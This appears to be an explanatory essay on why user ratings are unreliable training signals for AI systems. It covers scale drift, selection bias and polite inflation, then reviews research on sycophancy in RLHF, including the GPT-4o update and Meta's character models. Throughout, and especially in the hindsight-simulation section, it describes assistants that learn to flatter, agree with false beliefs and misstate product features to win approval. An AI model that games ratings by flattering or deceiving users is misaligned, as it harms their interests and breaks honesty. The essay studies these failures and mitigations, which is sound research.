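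Suppose a user rates each story against the previous one, giving it a 5 if they like both equally and adding or subtracting a point for each point of difference. If the system writes six stories that the user likes at 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, the ratings from the second story onward are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The ratings stay flat while the stories improve, then drop when the improvement stops. A system that treated these ratings as absolute scores would judge the last story to be the worst of the five, even though the user likes it as much as any of the others.

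This kind of error can look random when ratings are repeated. If the user rereads the second story after the sixth, they lower its rating from 6 to 2, although they like it as much as before. The usual calculation would treat the four-point difference as random error, but the user is following a fixed rule and would give the same two ratings if the sequence started again. Averaging the ratings would give 4, which doesn't describe the story or the user's standard.

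MacGlashan and colleagues dealt with the problem by assuming instead that a trainer's feedback measures how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do, and they designed a learning method around that assumption. For the story generator, this would mean adding up the improvements instead of averaging the ratings. If a 6 counts as one point of improvement and a 5 as none, then from a starting value of 4, the ratings of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5 correctly give 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8. If the user had been rating each story on its own merits, the same method would show an improvement that never happened.

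Changing the interface can reduce the reliance on this assumption. The system could show the user an old story beside each new one and ask which is better, so that the user judges both by the same standard. It could also ask the user to rate the same old story again every few weeks. If that rating falls, either the user's standards have risen or the user has grown tired of the story. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their advantage in engagement over four weeks, which is consistent with both explanations. Even a rating scale with a fixed reference point can't distinguish between them, because the user's reaction to the reference point may also change.

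## What happens when a system is trained to raise its ratings?

A system can use ratings to judge stories it has already written. When it also trains on those ratings to decide what to write next, they become less trustworthy, because training favors stories whose ratings are too high.

### Picking the highest rating

Suppose a system writes many stories, and the user rates each of them once. Across stories, the user's liking has a variance of 2, random error also has a variance of 2, and there is no systematic error. A single rating therefore has a reliability of 2/(2 + 2), or one half. The average rating is 5, so a story rated 9 is 4 points above average. If liking and error both follow bell curves, the same shrinkage calculation as before shows that we should expect the user's liking for that story to be only 2 points above average.

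The errors average zero across all the stories, but above zero across the ones with the highest ratings. A story can get a 9 because the user loves it or because the error happened to raise its rating, and most stories rated 9 benefited from both. If the user rated one of these stories again, we would expect a 7.

The gap grows as the system chooses from more stories (ignoring the fact that the scale stops at 10):

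| Stories to choose from | Highest rating, in points above average | Expected liking for that story, in points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Choosing the highest-rated story still helps the user, since expected liking rises in every row, but the system overestimates how much the user will like that story. Shrinkage corrects the overestimate and can also change the choice when some stories have more ratings than others. For example, a story with a single rating of 9 has an estimated liking of 7, which is lower than the estimate of about 7.7 for a story that averages 8 over ten ratings.

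### Selecting for the error

Systematic error can do more damage. Suppose the system can write compliments to the user into its stories, perhaps by giving the hero the user's name and talents. Each compliment lowers the user's liking by 1 point, but the user politely adds 1.5 points for it:

liking = quality − compliments

rating = quality + 0.5 × compliments

For a story with a quality of 7, this gives

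| Compliments | Liking | Politeness bonus | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

This problem might not show up in the system's early ratings. Suppose the quality of its first stories has a variance of 4, and half of them contain one compliment, regardless of quality. The correlation between rating and liking is then 0.93, because quality varies a lot and the number of compliments hardly varies. Training can change that, since adding a compliment is much easier than writing a better plot.

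A bonus in the ratings causes trouble when it depends on something the system controls. A user who adds 2 points to every story causes no such trouble, because the order of the stories stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies to the user's interests. Suppose each reassuring sentence in a piece of financial advice makes the user like it half a point more but serves their interests one point less. Adding such sentences will then raise ratings that perfectly measure liking, while making the advice worse.

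### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings were reasonable to try.

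OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A made-up example shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose a flattering remark lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its score from user ratings by 2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the remark changes the total by 0.8(−1) + 0.2(2) = −0.4, so training discourages flattery. If the primary signal has only 60% of the weight, the change is 0.6(−1) + 0.4(2) = +0.2, so training encourages it.

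Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and amount of use suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

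The user tests were unlikely to catch the fault because they relied largely on the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to gain. In the compliments example, users in such a test would prefer the story with six compliments to the one with none.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

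OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and said that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happens broadly. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would need to train the same update without them and compare the two models, but it described no such comparison.

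### Meta's experience with user reactions

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about how this kind of signal goes wrong. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main goal was engagement, which Meta divided into breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, if they used them at all).

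Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several user reactions, such as whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. The predictions of these two reactions correlated strongly with the scores of a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Even so, Nie and colleagues decided that models of user reactions were unfit for direct optimization, because they had found four biases:

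| Bias | What happens in the data | What the model learns to favor or detect |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | Long answers over clarifying questions |
| Ending bias | Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common | Flattery |
| Uneven ratios | The share of positive reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation | The activity, whatever the quality of the reply |
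| Confounding context | The user's mood earlier in the conversation predicts the reaction | The user's mood, whatever the quality of the reply |

A model that relies on the last two biases can predict reactions well and still be useless for choosing between replies, because two possible replies to the same message share the same activity and earlier conversation. The first two biases do distinguish between replies, but on the wrong basis.

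Meta still makes limited use of these predictions. Its system writes several replies to a message, ranks them, and keeps the best one as a training example if its score is high enough. The ranking partly depends on how likely the user is to give a thumbs-up and how likely they are to send another message. Meta doesn't use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would keep changing the model to raise them.

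The twelfth version showed that a reward model based on annotators' comparisons has limits too. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tested the new version on users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

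This version failed on engagement, the measure Meta was trying to raise. The most successful version increased depth by 19.4%, but longer use doesn't show that people were better off.

A habit can also grow during training for reasons other than reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model being trained was copying the style of the earlier conversation.

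### Do users approve of answers that may harm them?

Training on ratings is most dangerous if users give higher ratings to answers that serve them worse. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude. They first classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for the risk that the user would form distorted beliefs, leave moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions for them. Each of the three risks was rated on four levels, from none to severe. For distorted beliefs, the risk ranged from mild when the assistant failed to correct a mistaken statistic to severe when it confirmed a delusion.

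Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate collection of conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

But a risky conversation may not have harmed anyone. In the main sample, 0.076% of conversations had a severe risk of distorted beliefs, while 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted such beliefs and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret taking the assistant's advice may never return to say so. The classification is also approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but one level is enough to move a conversation from mild to moderate.

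The higher approval may also have little to do with the risky part of the answer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Someone who wants comfort after a breakup may be more likely to give a thumbs-up than someone fixing a program, regardless of what the assistant writes. An observational comparison can't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

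The share of risky conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Training on approval could explain this if it were making Claude worse, but the people who gave feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model.

A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to showing harm. Participants rated flattering advice more highly, but it made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A system trained on their ratings would have learned to give that advice. The study measured what people intended to do, though, and they may have made up with the other person anyway.

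### When training increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

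Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees in 40% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 60%. After training, the share of answers that agree depends on the rewards:

| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | β | Share that agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 83% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

In general,

change in share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z

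Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training. M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average among correcting answers, and Z is the average among all answers. In the first row, the change is 0.24 × 1.72/1.69, or about 24 percentage points.

Training therefore reduces sycophancy when the rewards favor correction. It also has little effect on a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. If the model had agreed in only 0.1% of its answers, the training in the first row would have raised that rate to about 0.3%.

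Stronger training can reverse the effect. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, and the tenth earns 5 because it is unusually charming. Corrections have the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), and weak training (β = 0.1) reduces agreement slightly, from 40% to 39%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises agreement to 79%, because the charming answers come to make up most of the output.

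The rewards come from people's comparisons of answers. If these comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections exactly when the log-odds that people prefer agreement are positive on average. A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee this. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in 90% of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so corrections get a slightly higher average score.

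People might favor answers that agree with a false belief because agreement seems kinder or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. They didn't test this, but it matters for ratings because the user who rates an answer has usually asked the question.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they then selected the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, agreement became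 more common for those questions and less common for the rest, as the theory predicts.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the first row of the table, a penalty of 1 point is just enough to keep agreement at 40%. They haven't tested this penalty, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement. The penalty also leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before training.

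### Sycophancy before preference training

That earlier sycophancy may be most of the problem. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and only after that train it on human or AI preferences between answers. The figures below show each model's sycophancy just before and just after the preference stage:

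| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

In four of the nine cases, preference training raised the rate of siding with the user's opinion, by an average of 4.2 points. In four others, it lowered the rate. The largest increase after fine-tuning, another 11.7 points, came from a different stage, OLMo 3's final training, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

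Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model that was associated with siding with the user, and measured how strongly different training examples produced it. On average, fine-tuning examples produced it about as strongly as preference examples, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

This evidence conflicts with the common belief that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. It is consistent with the theorems, which describe how preference training changes a model's sycophancy and allow the change to go either way. The theorems also help explain why some changes were small. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time before the preference stage, so that rate had little room to rise.

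The preference data for all three models contained the kind of bias that worries Shapira and colleagues, with preferred answers producing the sycophantic pattern more strongly than rejected ones. Yet sycophancy rose consistently only in OLMo 3. An average over a dataset may reveal little about the cases that matter in the theorems, where one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it.

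Human approval could also have influenced these models earlier, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence, and that their three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, may not represent larger ones. They also didn't study the effect of adding a signal from a product's own users to a model that had already been through all these stages, so their results can't settle what happened to GPT-4o.

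### Who judges, and what the system knows about the user

How much preference data favors sycophancy seems to depend on where the data come from. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons and used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one, minus how often it was less agreeable:

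| Dataset | Who made the comparisons | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the requests | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own questions, although the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a justified preference for agreement might teach a model to agree with users in general, whether or not they are right.

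Replacing human raters with AI judges could avoid some of this bias, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, but it can introduce another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

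The largest effect in the study required no training. Fourteen models received a series of messages designed to invite sycophancy, with and without a paragraph describing the user. The description raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference.

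This matters for any system that keeps a profile of what it infers a user wants. An assistant might correctly learn from ratings that a user takes pride in their business sense, and then be more likely to praise their plan to invest in a friend's restaurant. The profile seems to have less effect when it is further from the message. With a long conversation about science and programming between the two, adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by only about 4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users and deliberately difficult messages, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often real users receive worse answers because of one.

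## Can other evidence about the user supply what ratings lack?

The user who invested in a friend's restaurant gave the assistant's advice a 9, but might have given it a 2 a year later. With both ratings, a system could infer that the advice had pleased the user without helping them. Edits can also provide evidence. If a user deletes every joke from a story they rated 7, the deletions suggest that the rating was only polite. But the system still has to assume, in the first case, that the later rating is wiser and, in the second, that the user deleted the jokes because they disliked them and not, for example, to shorten the story.

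### Simulating the consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings favors answers that make users too optimistic. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a likely outcome before giving feedback:

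1. The assistant answers a customer's questions about some products.
2. A real or simulated customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. A language model, acting as a world model, simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the product does what they needed.
4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome gives feedback.
5. Developers train the assistant on this feedback as in ordinary RLHF.

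Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9(1) + 0.1(−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so a customer asked immediately would rate the lie higher. A customer asked after discovering that the television lacks 8K would value the purchase at −1 and rate the honest answer higher.

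The world model predicts the outcome without seeing what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes. But some mistakes could still lead to bad advice. For example, if the world model is too optimistic about restaurants, training would favor an assistant that steers users toward investing in them.

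The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step can vary by at most R. An evaluator who sees N steps can then misjudge the difference between two outcomes by up to

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the largest possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation that stops when the restaurant opens could therefore miss most of what matters to the investor.

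Liang and colleagues tested the method on small open models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. Customers scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet their requirement. Otherwise, their score was the price of the cheapest option that met the requirement, divided by the price they paid. For example, someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

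These are the shopping results for one model, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training on comparisons | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

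Customers gave the assistants trained on immediate feedback nearly perfect ratings, but on average would have done better by buying nothing. Hindsight feedback made the assistants slightly useful. The score under reinforcement learning was still 0.12 when the small assistant model also served as the world model, so the method didn't depend on an especially accurate simulation.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with an assistant trained in one of these two ways. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, a choice used to measure regret.

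| Assistant's training | First rating | Second rating | Customer's score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more useful assistant.

This is good evidence that hindsight can reveal a gap between what users like and what is in their interest. But the case was easy, because the researchers chose each participant's requirement and a single fact settled whether the purchase had met it. A simulation of the restaurant investment would have to predict whether the business would survive, what the loss would do to the friendship and how much this user would mind. Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the simulated outcomes to individual users in future work.

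An assistant can also exploit whatever the simulation leaves out. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, and learning that its racks were adjustable would not have revealed that the cheaper model had them too.

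### Asking again later

A system can also wait for the real outcome and then ask for a second rating. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with eight people for two weeks. A browser extension asked participants to rate their chatbot conversations, and to rate a conversation again if they later opened an email that seemed related to it. Of the 182 conversations recorded, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

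| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |

Most changes were downward, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing several qualities. Clarity fell every time it changed, but the drop wasn't significant, perhaps because a few participants accounted for most of the changes.

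The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that it was no longer in force. Another discussed a school project, then read several papers and raised the chatbot's scores for relevance and accuracy. Both participants based their later judgments on information they didn't have at first.

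But an email on the same topic doesn't show that someone acted on the chatbot's answer. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, where the consequences may be less serious than those of an investment. The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations again without such an email, so we can't tell how much of the change came from events rather than from the passage of time or being asked twice. One participant said the repeated surveys made them more critical of the chatbot's praise.

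Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias. Delayed ratings also depend partly on luck, so they are a better measure of later satisfaction than of informed endorsement.

### Learning what the feedback means

The methods so far assume a known way to tell good feedback from bad. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and treats anything the user does after an output, such as a gesture or a change in tone of voice, as a clue to a hidden reward. The reward is 1 if the output succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The system has to learn both a decoder that estimates the reward from the feedback and a policy for choosing outputs.

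This addresses the problem of scale use, because the system learns what a user's 7 means instead of assuming it. The feedback has to carry information about the reward, and in the original version it must depend only on the reward. Once we know whether a user liked a story, knowing which story it was should not help us predict their response.

Even then, the system can't tell which feedback means the user is pleased. A user who likes only humorous stories and presses a blue button when pleased and a green one when disappointed gives the same feedback as a user who likes only plain stories and uses the buttons the other way around. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar symmetrical pair to show that more feedback can't resolve the ambiguity.

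The 2021 method solves this by assuming that a known policy, such as choosing stories at random, usually disappoints the user. The system then looks for the policy and decoder with the greatest apparent advantage over random choice:

apparent advantage = (V − V_random) × D

Here V is the share of stories the user really likes under the new policy, and V_random is the same share under random choice. D is the decoder's average score for feedback on liked stories minus its average score for feedback on disliked ones. D is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that is always wrong.

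Suppose the user presses blue when pleased. The system can reach either of two conclusions:

| Kinds of story the user likes | Advantage if blue means good | Advantage if green means good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| 1 of 2 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |
| 9 of 10 | (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.1 | (0 − 0.9) × (−1) = 0.9 |

In the first row, the system correctly concludes that blue means good, because random stories usually disappoint this user and blue is the rarer response. In the second row, both conclusions fit equally well. In the last row, the user is easy to please, so the assumption is false and the system writes only the one kind of story the user dislikes.

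Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The system guessed each digit, then received a picture of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, without being told what these pictures meant. It learned to identify 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a system that received an explicit reward. The researchers had designed the feedback to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the result shows that the method can work when those assumptions hold.

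The polite reader breaks the independence assumption. Suppose this reader gives humorous stories a 9 when pleased and a 7 when not, and plain stories a 7 when pleased and a 5 when not. A single decoder can't determine whether a 7 means the reader was pleased. The 2022 version allows feedback to depend on the system's action as well as on the reward, so it can learn one decoder for humorous stories and another for plain ones. But it needs a baseline for each kind of story. For humorous stories, the baseline might be that fewer than half of those chosen at random would please the reader.

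Xie and colleagues tested this on 271 classification datasets in which the feedback contained both the action and the reward. The new method, which uses separate decoders, chose correctly 35.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the original and 58.0% for a system that received the reward directly. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method chose correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the system that received the reward. Separate decoders helped a great deal but needed a lot of data, which a single user may never provide.

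### Comments and behavior

Users also differ in how they express approval. "Not bad" can be high praise from one person and a complaint from another. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, let the feedback depend on the context, which can include who the user is. They assume that if a user likes two answers to the same question equally, both would produce the same kind of feedback.

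Their method first chooses answers at random and trains a model to guess, from the question and the user's comment, which answer the user saw. Suppose only one of five possible answers is good. An approving comment must have followed that answer, so the model can identify it with certainty. A disapproving comment could have followed any of the other four, so each has a probability of 25%. The system can therefore treat a comment as approving if it lets the model identify the answer confidently. As with the buttons, this works only if good answers are rare.

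Zhang and colleagues tested the method on written comments about answers to 20,000 questions. For each question, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller model wrote four bad ones. The large model also wrote the comments, playing a satisfied or dissatisfied user. The system learned to interpret comments on the first 10,000 questions, then learned which answers to choose for the rest using its estimated rewards.

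Real comments would be harder to decode than the simulated ones, because the simulated users had instructions to be satisfied or dissatisfied, and the good and bad answers came from models of very different ability. A real user might write "I didn't understand the part about taxes", which identifies the answer without approving of it. The polite reader might also write "Very funny!" after a story that bored them. A system that combines comments with ratings has to assume that both reflect the same preference, as SCoRa does for ratings and comparisons.

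What people do after reading an answer may be less affected by politeness than their ratings are. The browser extension in the two-week study also stored participants' browsing history on their own computers and asked permission to share what it had recorded between the two ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that participants often compared pages, checked other sources or visited several booking sites before acting on a chatbot's recommendation. The records helped participants remember why their opinion had changed, but the researchers didn't test whether a system could infer preferences from them. Someone might check an answer because they distrust it or because the decision is important. Three of the eight participants wanted finer control over what they shared.

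A story generator could collect simpler evidence:

| Evidence | What it could add to a rating of 7 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers "Would you like fewer jokes?" | Whether they like the humor itself | They may answer politely too |
| The user deletes the jokes | That they would rather read the story without them | They may only want it to be shorter |
| The user takes two seconds to choose this story over another | That the preference may be strong | They may have chosen without reading carefully |

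Edits may be the most useful of these for identifying readers who rate out of politeness, because someone who edits a story for their own use has little reason to be polite. But none of this evidence would have helped the investor on the day of the advice, since their comments, edits and quick decisions would have reflected the same delight as their rating.

### Changing how people answer

A developer can ask people to answer in the way its model of the rater assumes, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using pairs of clips from a driving game. A vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

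Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal. In clip A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, while in clip B it drives three moves toward the goal and collects none. Someone who adds up the points in each clip prefers A, which scores −1 to B's −3, but someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers B. The vehicle can still finish with 40 points, the best possible total, after clip B, but with only 36 after clip A.

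A system that assumes the wrong rule can badly misinterpret the answer. If someone wants coins but wants to reach the goal more, they may choose B because of the driving. A system that assumes people add up points can explain that choice in terms of moves and coins only by inferring that coins are bad.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule:

| Intervention | Result |
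|---|---|
| Show people the totals that the rule uses | Answers closely followed either rule |
| Train people to apply the rule | Answers closely followed either rule, but people trained on one task did not follow one of the rules on a new task |
| Change only the wording of the question | Answers moved toward either rule, but the effect was significant only for some rules and settings |

The first method isn't practical outside an experiment, because a developer who could calculate those totals would already know the preference. Training is practical but demanding, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that applying a rule in a new setting may be too tiring.

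Their experiments used comparisons, but the same idea could apply to ratings. A system could ask the schoolteacher to give a 10 to any story she would happily read again and a 5 to one she neither liked nor disliked. If she followed these instructions, the system would no longer need to estimate how harshly she grades.

Such instructions may change the preference a person expresses, not just how clearly they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to leave people's underlying goals unchanged. The distinction between a person's goals and the preferences they express is clear in a game with fixed points, but harder to maintain for stories. A reader who has no overall opinion until the system asks for one might judge a story by how much they want to reread it only because the instructions mention rereading. The system would then receive more consistent ratings of something the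 reader may not care about.

Avoiding instructions doesn't solve this problem, because the wording of any question can also influence the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train a system. A developer could test whether instructions change users' preferences by giving them to half the users and later letting everyone choose stories without them. If the instructions only clarify the ratings, they should help the system predict these choices. If the two groups choose differently, the instructions have probably influenced the users' preferences too.

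### Choosing when two preferences remain

Several possible user preferences may still fit all this evidence. A system can then choose an output acceptable under all of them, as Lazzati and Metelli propose in their work on partial identifiability.

Suppose a user rates a plain story 6, a story with a few jokes 7 and a full comedy 8. The system has narrowed the explanations to two. The user may enjoy humor and rate accurately, or may slightly dislike humor and add two points for a few jokes and four for a comedy. The loss is how much less the user likes a story than their favorite:

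| Next story | Liking if the user enjoys humor | Liking if the user is polite | Loss if the user enjoys humor | Loss if the user is polite | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A few jokes | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full comedy | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A system that takes the ratings at face value writes the comedy. The robust choice is the story with a few jokes, because it is never more than one point worse than the user's favorite.

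This protection can raise the average loss. If 90% of users who give these ratings enjoy humor, the comedy has an average loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the story with a few jokes. The robust choice makes more sense when the system has no reliable estimate of that percentage, or when the worst case is serious. A disappointing story does little harm, but a user who follows bad financial advice may lose their savings.

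The calculation also depends on how much more each possible user likes one story than another. If these differences were three times as large for the user who enjoys humor, the worst-case losses would be 6 for the plain story, 3 for the one with a few jokes and 2 for the comedy, so the comedy would become the robust choice. The system also has to include the true preference among its candidates without including too many absurd ones, since probably no story is acceptable under every imaginable preference.

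The system can use the same table to decide what to ask next. If the user chose anonymously and honestly between the plain story and the comedy, the system would learn which explanation was right and could reduce the worst-case loss from 1 to 0, whereas a hundred more ratings that fit both explanations would leave it at 1.
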